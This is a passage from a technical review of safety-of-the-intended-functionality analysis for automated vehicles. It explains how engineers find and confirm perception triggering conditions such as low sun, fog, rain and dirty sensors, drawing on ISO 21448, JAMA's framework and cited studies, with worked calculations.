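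The overall bound is also weak. It allows one crash in about 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres if intersections are 500 metres apart and each has a stopped car. This is partly due to deliberate caution, such as treating every instance of the pattern as a crash. But the calculation also makes one important optimistic assumption, that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues accept this for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later frame too. They propose a different formula for unusual cars, and glare needs one for the same reason. Whether a team has enough data to prove that it meets a limit is a separate statistical problem.

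### Components without a safety rating

This kind of analysis covers only the components chosen for it. Abbaspour and colleagues argue for re-examining QM-rated components, using the example of a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but the component wrongly locates it on the motorway. The function offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

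The possible injuries are rated as severe, the event as normally controllable and the exposure as low. Under ISO 26262, this combination gives a QM rating. The first screening under ISO 21448 considers only severity and controllability, not exposure. Low exposure can therefore lower the ISO 26262 rating without removing the SOTIF hazard.

The example shows that a QM rating is a poor reason to skip the analysis, but not how often such a component causes harm, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. Their proposed requirements also show why the link to vehicle-level risk matters. They allow the component one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres. Their sample target for the vehicle is one undesired event per million kilometres. The two figures are consistent only if at most one false classification in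 1,000 leads to such an event, and Abbaspour and colleagues leave this to be checked in validation tests.

### What tracking and fusion absorb

A tracker handles short, scattered misses well. In the system that Salay and colleagues studied, two separate groups of nine misses would do no harm. Once the tracker has dropped a vehicle, though, the effects can continue after the vehicle is detected again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

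Filtering over time also suppresses false positives, but it delays the vehicle's reaction. The last-resort brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) uses rules that require several consecutive urgent scans, which keeps false alarms rare. In the low-sun example, waiting for three detections instead of one would use up two of the 12 spare frames. A tracker cannot help with a vehicle that the detector has never found, and the planner receives no warning that anything is missing. *TRIM* (2026) tries to provide such a warning by monitoring the detector's internal activity over a sequence of frames for signs of current or imminent misses.

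Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, helps when their errors have different causes. Radar is largely immune to poor lighting, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, so it can compensate for a camera when the sun is low. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, so a car that relies on those two may lose both at once. According to the same paper, fusion can also mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so the car may be relying on its last good sensor without detecting the fault.

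Even separately built networks tend to fail on the same inputs. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights, and even the most diverse ones had errors with a correlation of nearly 0.6. If two detectors each miss 1% of objects independently, both miss the same object in 0.01% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss it in about 0.6% of cases, so the second detector removes less than half of the misses. Giving the networks views from different simulated sensors lowered the correlation, but not enough to treat them as independent. The experiments used small academic data sets, so the value of 0.6 does not carry over to cars. However, a safety argument that multiplies two miss rates needs evidence that the errors are independent.

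### Injecting errors into the object list

Engineers can also work forwards by corrupting the output of perception and watching what the car does. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. They call any distortion of the object list a hallucination, including missing objects. About half of the runs had no injected errors, and roughly 1% of these baseline runs ended in a collision.

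| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Duration affected collisions here too. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds by 2.34 and permanent ones by 3.86. The real difference is probably larger, because on average only about 18% of runs in the permanent condition contained any error, while nearly every run in the intermittent condition did. In the permanent condition, a single draw at the start decided whether a run would contain an error.

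Nascimento and colleagues also report that the injected errors reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle by 1.6 metres on average. This result is doubtful because the reduction was almost as large when errors had a 1% probability (1.62 metres) as when they had a 50% probability (1.77 metres). In half of the 1% conditions, about 99 runs in 100 contained no error, so something else in the set-up probably accounts for most of the difference. The collision results are more credible, since the odds of a collision did not change significantly at error probabilities of 1% or 5% and rose to 8.53 times the baseline at 50%.

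The ranking of error types is specific to one intersection and one simple controller. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the crossing traffic. For another manoeuvre, engineers would have to repeat the experiment with errors that resemble those of their own detector. The perception error models used in simulation searches are meant to produce such errors.

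## How analysts list triggering conditions

Engineers can use error injection to rank the perception errors that endanger a car, but they must still find out what on the road causes those errors. Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, they work from the specification and the hazardous behaviours already identified, and record their findings in a worksheet.

### The workshop and its worksheet

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analyse triggering conditions for the emergency brake of SPIDER, a driverless test robot with four lidars. In the nominal scenario, the robot drives at constant speed towards a stationary object on a dry one-way road in clear weather. The team keeps a database of potential conditions, sorted into increasingly specific categories, such as environment, weather, snow and heavy snow.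 They select the conditions that make sense for the ODD and add them to the nominal scenario one at a time, so that they can easily tell which condition caused an effect. Developers and domain experts then discuss how each condition could affect the sensors, the software that interprets their data, the decision to brake and the brakes themselves.

Analysts enter each triggering condition as a row in a worksheet, with columns for cause, consequence, severity, exposure, intended reaction, deviation from that reaction and countermeasure. For example, the lidar may detect heavy fog as an object, making the robot brake unnecessarily. A condition can need two rows if it has two different consequences. Heavy snow may shorten the lidar's range so that the robot brakes too late, or create ghost points that make it brake unnecessarily.

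The row for heavy rain is plausible but doesn't specify how much braking the robot would have to lose before it collided. The concern is that a wet road could lengthen the stopping distance beyond the distance at which the robot starts to react. With the paper's parameters for 50 km/h, the robot starts to react at 40 metres. This allows for one second of response time, during which the robot might accelerate, followed by braking at 5 metres per second squared. A robot that holds its speed during that second can still stop in time if it brakes at 3.7 metres per second squared. Heavy rain would therefore have to reduce the robot's braking by about a quarter before it caused a collision.

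A worksheet for the camera-only car in the low sun might begin like this. It uses the frame limits calculated earlier for 50 km/h.

| Potential triggering condition | Suspected insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Response acceptable? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle against a low sun, dry road | Network detects few vehicles in glare | Late or no braking | Not if glare hides the vehicle for more than 12 frames | Record whole approaches at several sun angles |
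| The same on a wet road | The same, with glare from the road as well | Late or no braking | Not if glare hides it for more than 6 frames | Add a radar or lower the permitted speed |
| Stopped vehicle beyond a tunnel that opens towards the sun | Camera exposure adapts slowly | Late braking | Unknown | Count missed frames after the exit |
| Long shadow of a bridge across the lane | Network reports the shadow as a vehicle | Needless braking | Depends on how often it happens | Compare the rate with the acceptance criterion |
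| Low sun on a smeared windscreen | No requirement covers a dirty windscreen | Late or no braking | Nothing to judge it against | Write the requirement, then test |

The team uses the fourth column to decide whether to change the function or plan tests. Analysts can enter "unknown" as long as someone orders the test that will replace it with an answer. If no reasonable countermeasure brings the risk within the acceptance criterion, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues carry the row over to the residual risk evaluation. For that evaluation, the team needs to know how often the condition occurs, but the frequency varies by country and is not always public.

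### What each method finds

ISO names methods for filling in such a worksheet but describes them only in general terms. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, apply them to a trajectory planner for German motorways. The planner uses model predictive control, so every 50 milliseconds it calculates the best path for the next six seconds. They judge ten of the standard's methods relevant and carry out six. They also survey locations, a method from a separate list for planning software.

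| Method | Example of what it found |
|---|---|
| ODD, use cases and scenarios | In a traffic jam, the planner does not help to form a lane for ambulances |
| System architecture | The planner and the steering controller both correct the path, so a gust of wind may set off oscillations |
| Functional dependencies | A wild boar appears suddenly and the planner cannot find a new path in time |
| Algorithms and their outputs | The planner's simplified vehicle model may be wrong for a car with a very uneven load |
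| Boundary values | The strongest permitted side wind meets the steepest permitted bank angle |
| Common triggering conditions | Direct sunlight makes lane markings unrecognisable |
| Environment and location | The motorway ends, or oil has spilled on the road |

The resulting list has 40 numbered triggering conditions, several with variants, and 14 functional insufficiencies. Some entries come from questioning an assumption. For example, the ODD states that all vehicles drive forwards, but a driver in a traffic jam may reverse, and the planner may then find no collision-free path. Conrad and Schildbach know of no specific triggering condition for one insufficiency, the numerical solver's failure to find any solution. They keep it on the list, which is sensible because the worksheet then records a weakness whose triggering conditions analysts still need to look for.

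The analysis also changed the function. Stopping from 130 km/h within the planner's six-second horizon requires a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, which a wet road may not allow. At the lowest friction in the original ODD, the vehicle can stop within six seconds only from speeds up to about 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach therefore make the maximum speed depend on the available braking. They also restrict the planner to roads with a game fence and raise the minimum temperature from −20 °C to +4 °C, which excludes much of a German winter.

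The analysts found some conditions by more than one method. A wrong-way driver, for instance, came up in both the scenario analysis and the survey of locations. This overlap is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete, because the same analysts applied every method. They did not analyse requirements, field experience, interfaces or actuators. They also assumed that the planner receives a complete list of objects, so a vehicle hidden by glare lies outside their analysis. For many of the common conditions, including sunlight on lane markings, they could not tell whether the weakness would be in the planner or elsewhere in the car. A carmaker that buys such a planner needs a separate worksheet for perception.

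### Forwards from a limit, backwards from a hazard

An analyst can start from a known limit and look for scenes that expose it. If a camera network is weak at low contrast, the analyst might think of a white lorry against a bright sky or a grey car in fog. The physical limits of each sensor supply many such starting points. The analyst can also start from a hazardous behaviour and work back to its causes, for which ISO suggests a cause tree, an adaptation of the fault trees of conventional safety engineering. If the low-sun car also had a radar, a small tree might look like this:

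- **The car does not brake in time for a stopped vehicle.** Either of these is enough:
  - The road is too slippery for the car to stop, although the planner knows about the vehicle.
  - The planner receives no vehicle for more than 12 frames. This requires both of the following:
    - The camera network misses the vehicle, because of low sun or because an unusual load covers its rear.
    - The radar does not compensate, because its software discards the vehicle as part of the roadside or because water on its cover weakens the signal.

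The camera and the radar may not miss vehicles independently here. After a shower, a wet road reflects the sun into the camera while water may still cover the radar, so one cause acts on both branches. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, criticises cause trees for assuming this independence. He also objects that they treat causes as either present or absent and effects as certain, whereas glare varies continuously and hides only some vehicles. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from one failure at a time, so it would not find the combined failure of camera and radar.

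In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst works backwards from commands, asking when giving or omitting one would be unsafe and what wrong assessment of the situation could lead the controller to do so. In ISO's example, which Adee reproduces, a highway pilot does not brake before an imminent collision because it wrongly assesses the way as clear. The suggested causes include a blocked or badly mounted sensor and a data bus too busy to deliver a message in time. Some of these are closer to faults under ISO 26262 than to triggering conditions, so the team has to sort them afterwards. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) also use STPA to identify triggering conditions in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*.

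A study published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) worked both from hazards to their causes and from known system limits to hazards. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analysed a generic Level 3 system, which drives on the highway while a driver stays ready to take over. They defined four hazards, such as leaving the lane, then examined the known limits of sensors and algorithms, and finally used STPA to look for further causes. They identified 59 potential triggering events from system limits and 22 from foreseeable misuse, along with 126 possible countermeasures. They did no simulation or testing.

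The study follows the preliminary 2019 specification, which uses the looser term "triggering event". One of the 59 entries is that the lane software may misjudge the edges of features. Under the 2022 definitions, this is an error inside the system, and the entry doesn't include a scene that would cause it. Another entry is more useful because it includes skid marks and traces of old lane markings, which a tester can find. Because the list mixes system errors with road conditions, its length is a poor measure of how many road conditions the study discovered.

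To prompt ideas, Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables, many of them from the codes that NHTSA uses to describe fatal crashes. These codes record odd behaviour by other drivers, which helped the team recognise that a system may follow a swerving vehicle when lane markings are missing.

### Using recorded data to find what experts missed

Crash records describe what has gone wrong for human drivers, but a network can fail on things that give people no trouble. Adee mentions that Volvo's system for detecting large animals could not handle the way kangaroos move. An engineer in Sweden could easily omit hopping from a list of triggering conditions. Teams can widen a brainstorm with little effort by asking a language model for further edge cases. Its suggestions come without evidence that the car would fail, so teams enter them in the worksheet as potential conditions, like any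 others.

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues instead use recordings to show experts where their list explains too little. The researchers put the list into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those it influences and a table gives the probabilities for each connection. Two experts drew the arrows. In their diagram, weather affects the road surface and the illumination, and both of these affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (an object partly outside the sensor's view) then affect whether the detector misses a vehicle.

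The tables come from counting labelled recordings:

P(miss | conditions) = missed vehicles under these conditions / all vehicles under these conditions

Adee and colleagues learned the tables from a random 80% of the data and used the other 20% to look for surprising outcomes. For each vehicle in the test data, they looked up the probability of the actual outcome in the tables. They calculated a p-value, the share of training outcomes that were at least as improbable. Because many outcomes have the same probability, the p-value is a range, and a vehicle whose range straddles the 5% threshold counts as a fraction of a vehicle. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its vehicles fell below the threshold.

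Suppose the tables give a clearly visible vehicle a 1% chance of being missed, and only 2% of training outcomes were that improbable. A miss then has a p-value of at most about 2%. In a scene with 30 vehicles, one such miss is not enough to flag the scene, but two are. Any improbable outcome counts, so detecting a well-hidden vehicle can count too.

The experts looked at each flagged scene and either proposed a missing condition or attributed the scene to chance. If suitable labels existed for a proposed condition, Adee and colleagues added it to the network, learned the tables again and recounted the flagged scenes. A lower count supported the proposal, but the experts made the final decision.

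They tried the method on a test car with four roof-mounted lidars and a neural network as the detector, mostly on European highways. They describe the data as around 20,000 instances, but their counts by road type add up to 200,508. On average the test flagged 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to review. In the round on missed vehicles, the experts found a possible new condition in 33 scenes and none in 29. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) 11 times and cars loaded on a trailer five times. In eight cases they suspected an error in the ground truth instead.

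| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Road type affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed as a cause of misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

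The evidence for traffic density is fairly good, although Adee and colleagues concede that an unknown third factor could explain the result. The result for road type was inconclusive because only 863 of the instances came from urban roads. The rejection of vehicle activity is less convincing than the 29% figure makes it seem, because each added variable divides the data into smaller groups, which can change how rare an outcome looks even if the variable has a real effect. Adee and colleagues did not test vehicle dimensions, although the experts had named them as often as traffic density.

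The study counts missed vehicles up to 140 metres ahead or behind and 50 metres to either side, whether or not they were in the way. It therefore links dense traffic to missed vehicles but not to hazardous behaviour, so under the standard dense traffic is still only a *potential* triggering condition. The method also depends on what the recordings contain. For a camera, it could flag scenes with a low sun, and an expert could then add the sun's position to the network, but only if someone had driven towards the sun while recording.

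### Confirming a potential condition

To confirm a condition, testers add it to a scenario that the car normally handles and compare the results. They first have to turn a phrase such as "heavy snow" into numbers. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, do this with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of scenario elements and their relations. They add a step to the standard's causal chain, so that a triggering condition consists of one or more scenario constraints, which act on a performance insufficiency and may lead to hazardous behaviour. In its simplest form, heavy snow means visibility of at most 500 metres. A fuller version also limits the light to between 1 and 2,000 lux and multiplies the road's friction by 0.8.

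The test software generates cases with these constraints and measures an outcome such as time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues compare the outcome with nominal performance to find the threshold at which the condition begins to affect performance. Testers can do the same on hardware such as the SPIDER robot. Neither paper reports results from such tests.

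In the low-sun example, the nominal car detects the stopped vehicle at 40 metres and reaches full braking half a second later, with 2.4 seconds to collision. To stop in time on a dry road, it needs at least 1.2 seconds to collision when full braking starts. Testers would increase the simulated glare step by step and record the time to collision at that point. Glare that reduces it to 1.8 seconds worsens performance, but the car still stops in time. Only glare that reduces it below 1.2 seconds is a confirmed triggering condition for a collision at this speed. Because a difference from nominal performance is not enough to confirm a triggering condition, the team has to set the tolerable limit before the test. A negative result is also reliable only to the extent that the simulated glare is realistic.

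### Too many combinations

Adding one condition at a time makes causes easy to identify but misses conditions that are harmful only together. If a team treated each of the 210 variables in the NHTSA study as either present or absent, it would have 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million groups of three to consider. The team could rule out many of these as impossible or irrelevant, but far too many would remain to review in a workshop.

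Testers can use the ontology to build combinations from existing parts. For heavy snow at night, the software merges both sets of constraints and applies the stricter limit wherever they overlap, so the light level falls below 1 lux. This is convenient, but it can miss interactions between conditions. At night, falling snow scatters light from the car's own headlights back into the camera, and neither set of constraints includes that effect.

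Conrad and Schildbach limit their boundary-value analysis to pairs of extreme values and leave most other parameters at normal levels. With 12 parameters, each with a minimum and a maximum, this would reduce the combinations per manoeuvre from 4,096 to 264. The pairs are still only candidates, because the large simulation study needed to confirm them has not yet been done.

Combination testing, an established technique in software engineering, needs fewer tests because each one varies many conditions. A test that sets 20 conditions covers 190 pairs of values. Twenty conditions with three possible values each have about 3.5 billion combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. If a test fails, any of the 20 conditions could be responsible, so testers must then remove conditions one by one to find which ones caused the failure.

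Testing all pairs of conditions can still miss a dangerous combination of three or four. For example, the planner's short horizon causes a crash only if the car is moving fast, the road is slippery, an obstacle stands just out of range and no other lane is free. Conrad and Schildbach found this weakness by considering the length of the planner's horizon, without running any tests.

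## What degrades cameras, lidar and radar

Engineers can find many of a sensor's weaknesses by considering how it measures. A camera depends on light from the scene, a lidar on the return of its own laser light, and a radar on an echo that stands out from other echoes. Physics describes fairly well how fog, low sun or a metal pole disturbs these measurements, so analysts can start from a catalogue of known effects.

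The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) includes such a catalogue of "perception disturbances" in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026). JAMA sorts possible causes by whether they arise in the car and its sensor, in the surroundings or in the object to be detected. Each sensor has a matrix with the causes as rows and the ways a measurement can go wrong, such as overexposure, as columns. JAMA treats causes that share a column as interchangeable because they act through the same mechanism. Testers can therefore pick one they can reproduce well, provided its severity covers everything expected in the ODD.

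In an annex, JAMA covers 11 mechanisms, five for radar and three each for lidar and cameras. For each, it describes the effect and models it physically. It then identifies the causes that change the model's parameters, sets ranges for them, and combines them with a traffic manoeuvre to form a test scenario.

### Cameras

Each camera pixel converts the light it receives during the exposure into a number with an upper limit, so everything too bright for that limit appears as the same white. In darkness, random noise can hide a faint object, and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves.

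JAMA's entry on overexposure covers the low-sun case. It models a pixel's value as the brightness of the scene multiplied by the exposure time, the amplification and several constants. Software adjusts the exposure according to the average brightness of the previous frame, so any correction comes at least one frame late. Suppose a camera in a tunnel is set so that anything above 500 candela per square metre appears white, and the road outside averages 5,000. If the software can at most halve the exposure between frames, the limit rises to 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and then 8,000. The road outside is therefore white in the first 4 of the 12 frames that the car in the earlier example can lose at 50 km/h.

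A low sun and the shaded rear of a stopped vehicle can appear in the same image. If the camera cannot represent both, a shorter exposure recovers detail near the sun but turns the vehicle black, so giving the camera time to adjust does not help. JAMA tests overexposure in four manoeuvres: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, the car ahead brakes, or the test car keeps its lane. Testers vary the camera settings, the light source and the reflectivity of the target. The second can be especially difficult because a lorry leaving the lane may expose the camera to the sun just as it reveals the obstacle.

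Fog lowers contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background. JAMA uses Koschmieder's model, in which contrast falls exponentially with distance:

C = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast in clear air, d is the distance, and β measures how strongly the fog weakens light. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, β is about 3/V. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre, so a vehicle 40 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast. A grey car on grey asphalt might have a contrast of 10% in clear air, which would fall to 3% at 40 metres. A network that needs 5% contrast would first detect this car at 23 metres. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the test car needs 23 metres to react and stop, so a single missed frame would leave it too little room. JAMA therefore gives its test objects the same colour as the background.

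Drops on the lens or windscreen distort whatever is behind them, and dirt hides it. A stopped vehicle straight ahead barely moves within the image as the car approaches, so one smear can cover it for much of the approach. The detector then misses the vehicle in many consecutive frames, too many for a tracker to fill in.

### Lidar

A lidar emits short laser pulses and measures how long each reflection takes to return, which is 267 nanoseconds for an object 40 metres away. The receiver detects an object as a peak in the returning light, so it misses the object if the peak is too weak or if other light hides it.

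Distance weakens lidar detection partly because the beams spread out. If the beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide reflects about 56 of them at 25 metres but only three or four at 100 metres. A detector then has to recognise a person from those few points, even in perfect weather.

An object's surface also affects how well lidar detects it. Black paint absorbs much of the pulse, and a mirror-like finish reflects it away from the sensor unless the surface faces the lidar. JAMA therefore uses black and mirror-finished cars as difficult targets. For debris, it uses tyres, although the survey it cites, by the motorway operator NEXCO Central Japan, counted almost three times as many plastic and fabric items as car parts. JAMA argues that driving over a plastic sheet does little harm. This reasoning makes sense for missed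 objects, but a team worried about needless braking should also test plastic sheets.

Fog weakens lidar more than it weakens a camera's view, because the laser light crosses it twice. If the fog in the example attenuates the laser as much as visible light, only 9% of the signal from 40 metres gets through, before counting the normal loss with distance. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse back towards the sensor, which can create false points nearby, as can snow and spray.

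JAMA's worked example of this effect is rain. The power received from an object, or from the raindrops at some distance, is proportional to:

reflectivity × share of light that survives the rain / distance²

Because they are closer, raindrops 5 metres from a lidar can produce as strong an echo as a vehicle at 50 metres while reflecting only a hundredth as much light. The rain in between weakens the vehicle's echo further. In light rain, the echoes from drops stay below the detection threshold. In heavy rain, they can rise above it while the vehicle's echo drops below it, so the lidar reports points where there is only rain and none on the vehicle.

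JAMA sets the rain for the tests at 50 millimetres per hour, with drop sizes and fall speeds measured at a Japanese research facility that produces artificial rain. Testers vary the rain and the target's shape and reflectivity while another car cuts in, leaves the lane or brakes, or a pedestrian crosses. The rain parameters come from one nozzle setting, so a good result would not show that the lidar works in the spray behind a lorry.

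### Radar

Automotive radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz. It calculates an object's distance from the delay of the echo, its relative speed from the shift in frequency, and its direction from differences between several antennas. JAMA gives the power of the echo as:

P = Pₜ G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ r⁴)

Pₜ is the transmitted power, G the antenna's gain in the object's direction, λ the wavelength and r the distance. The radar cross-section σ measures how strongly the object reflects radar waves and depends on its size, material, shape and orientation. The echo's power falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance reduces it to a sixteenth. If a pedestrian has a twentieth of a car's cross-section, a radar that can just detect the car at 150 metres detects the pedestrian only within about 71 metres. The same car can also be much harder to detect when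 it stands at an angle.

JAMA's entry on roadside structures describes a pedestrian in front of a pole. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away and the pole is one metre behind, being closer strengthens the pedestrian's echo by only 14% relative to the pole's. If the pole reflects ten times as strongly, the pedestrian's echo has about a ninth of the power of the pole's, and the two peaks can merge. Measuring speed does little to separate them, because radar measures speed along the line of sight and a crossing pedestrian moves mostly across that line. At 50 metres, a radar that cannot separate objects less than 4° apart could merge the pole with anyone within 3.5 metres of it, a distance that takes 2.5 seconds to walk at 5 km/h.

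In the resulting test, the car drives in the middle of its lane at the ODD's maximum speed. An adult or child crosses at 5 to 8 km/h in front of a metal or concrete pole between 50 and 300 millimetres thick. Testers vary the distance across the radar's whole detection range. The entry is useful because it is specific enough to build a test from, unlike a worksheet row such as "radar may miss pedestrians".

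Radar echoes that bounce off a guardrail or wall can also make the software report a ghost object where there is none. Reflections from the road can cancel the direct echo. For a radar and a reflecting point both half a metre above the road, this happens when they are about 128, 64 or 43 metres apart. A real vehicle reflects from many heights, so its signal usually weakens at such distances without vanishing, and a moving car soon passes through them.

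Bridges, metal signs and manhole covers cause clutter, strong echoes from objects that are not in the car's way. A radar that measures height poorly may not distinguish a bridge from a stopped lorry. Software that ignores stationary echoes to prevent needless braking may also ignore the lorry. JAMA describes a related case in which a car climbs towards a crest with a metal sign beyond it. The radar points up at the sign, while the vehicle it should detect is near the edge of its view and returns a weaker echo. Interference from other cars' radars can also raise the noise or create false signals.

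### Checklists and cause trees

A catalogue can also start from a systematic list of questions. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz et al., 2015) adapts the chemical industry's hazard and operability analysis to computer vision. It divides the path of information, from the light source through the air and the objects to the camera and the algorithm, into seven "locations" with 52 parameters in total. It combines each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "less" and "faster". For example, "less" applied to the transparency of the air suggests fog, and "part of" applied to an object suggests partial occlusion.

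At least three analysts covered each location, and the work took a year. The 884 combinations produced 947 meaningful entries, because some combinations had several interpretations and others had none. By 2023 the checklist had more than 1,000 entries, according to the dissertation *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023).

In a test of the list on stereo matching, which calculates depth from two camera images, six algorithms performed worse where the images contained listed hazards than they did on average. Zendel and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, found a similar link with nine algorithms and a checklist tailored to the task. These results are good evidence that the entries point to difficult images, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, since an image can be difficult for an unlisted reason and stereo matching is a different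 task from detecting pedestrians.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) discusses using the checklist to measure how much of the problem a test set covers, and warns of a combinatorial explosion, which analysts also face in a workshop. The original 947 entries already form about 448,000 pairs.

PerCollECT (Perception Sensor Collaborative Effect and Cause Tree) is an open-source framework that applies cause trees to sensors. GitHub's listing for *PerCollECT for Lidar Sensors* links to separate trees for lidar, radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. The engineering company Persival uses the framework to derive requirements for sensor simulation. According to its entry in ASAM's *Specification of Perception Sensor Simulation*, it combines SOTIF triggering conditions with an analysis of which causes, effects and phenomena are relevant. A tree shows more clearly than a checklist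 where two conditions act on the same part of the measurement, but it does not indicate how often the effects occur unless someone adds probabilities.

### Dirty lenses and misaligned sensors

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* sorts sensor problems by root cause, so mud on the sensor window counts as environmental and misalignment as a calibration fault. But the environmental group also includes water that seeps into the housing and short-circuits the electronics. This is a hardware failure even if rain is the root cause, so the category alone does not determine which standard applies.

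JAMA counts some faults as disturbances until the car detects them. Its radar matrix lists a sensor that has shifted beyond its adjustment range "until detection of misalignment", along with wear too slight for fault detection to catch. A radar that points 1° to one side misplaces a vehicle 100 metres away by 1.75 metres, half the width of a typical lane, so the car may brake for traffic in the next lane or overlook a vehicle in its own.

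Both treatments are useful because functional safety engineers need to prevent or detect the misalignment, and perception engineers need to know what the car will do while the sensor is misaligned. A dirty camera can also be treated both ways. The mud is a potential triggering condition, a broken washer pump is a fault, and a missing requirement to detect mud is an insufficiency of specification. If each team assumes the other is handling the dirty camera, neither may test for it.

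Some problems occur only when a fault and an external condition are both present. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a camera and lidar that have drifted out of alignment and then encounter fog. The fusion software has to match weaker signals that no longer line up. Engineers would assume correct alignment if they analysed only the fog, and might assume clear air if they analysed only the drift.

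### Conditions that affect several sensors

The value of a second sensor depends on which conditions the two have in common.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Overexposure and flare | Noise from sunlight at the laser's wavelength | Largely unaffected |
| Darkness | Noise and blur | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Fog | Lower contrast | Weaker echoes, false points | Little effect |
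| Heavy rain | Lower contrast, drops on the lens | Weaker echoes, false points | Weaker signal, mainly from water on the cover |
| Snow or mud on the sensor | Hidden areas | Blocked beams | Weaker signal |

Low sun can degrade lidar as well as cameras. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes lidar as independent of ambient illumination, which is true in the sense that it works at night. But JAMA points out that a lidar's optical filter cannot remove sunlight at the laser's own wavelength, and this light can saturate the receiver or mask a weak echo. For the camera-only car in the low sun, an added radar would therefore be more independent of the camera than an added lidar, although a lidar might still detect the stopped vehicle.

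Heavy rain and snow are harder to compensate for because they affect all three sensors. JAMA rates the impact of an even film of water or a layer of snow on the radar's surface as great, because it leads to missed objects. Rain also lengthens the stopping distance, so perception gets worse when the car has less margin for error. Mounting position also matters because wipers can clear the windscreen in front of a camera but can't reach a radar in the bumper.

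### Clear images that the network misreads

None of the formulas gives a detection rate. The 5% threshold in the fog example comes from a definition of visibility, and a given network may need more or less contrast. Engineers therefore have to measure how many objects their detector misses at each distance and level of fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* includes software for degrading recorded data, with 94 routines at four levels of severity. Its published examples show the degraded recordings but don't show how many objects a detector misses in them.

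JAMA's rule that causes with the same mechanism are interchangeable is also less reliable for learned perception than for the sensor. Fog and a greasy windscreen both reduce contrast, but a network trained on thousands of foggy images and almost none taken through grease may handle only the fog. Testers who choose fog because it is easier to reproduce would then miss the network's weakness with grease. For a neural network, it is safer to test several causes from the same column, starting with those that are rare in the training data.

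JAMA acknowledges that no single method represents all camera recognition, and it explains its camera entries using classical computer vision, in which software extracts features and matches them to known objects. Its camera matrix has a column for objects missing from the training data, but the three worked camera entries cover occlusion, loss of contrast and overexposure. *CV-HAZOP* includes the algorithm as a location, but analysts cannot use its generic guide words to identify which images a particular network will misread.

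A network can also misinterpret good sensor data. In the lidar study by Adee and colleagues, experts suspected that cars on trailers caused misses. Those cars could be close, dry and well lit. A camera could likewise take a sharp picture of a vehicle whose load hides its usual outline. Analysts need other ways to classify such unusual objects and scenes, because the measurement itself is sound.

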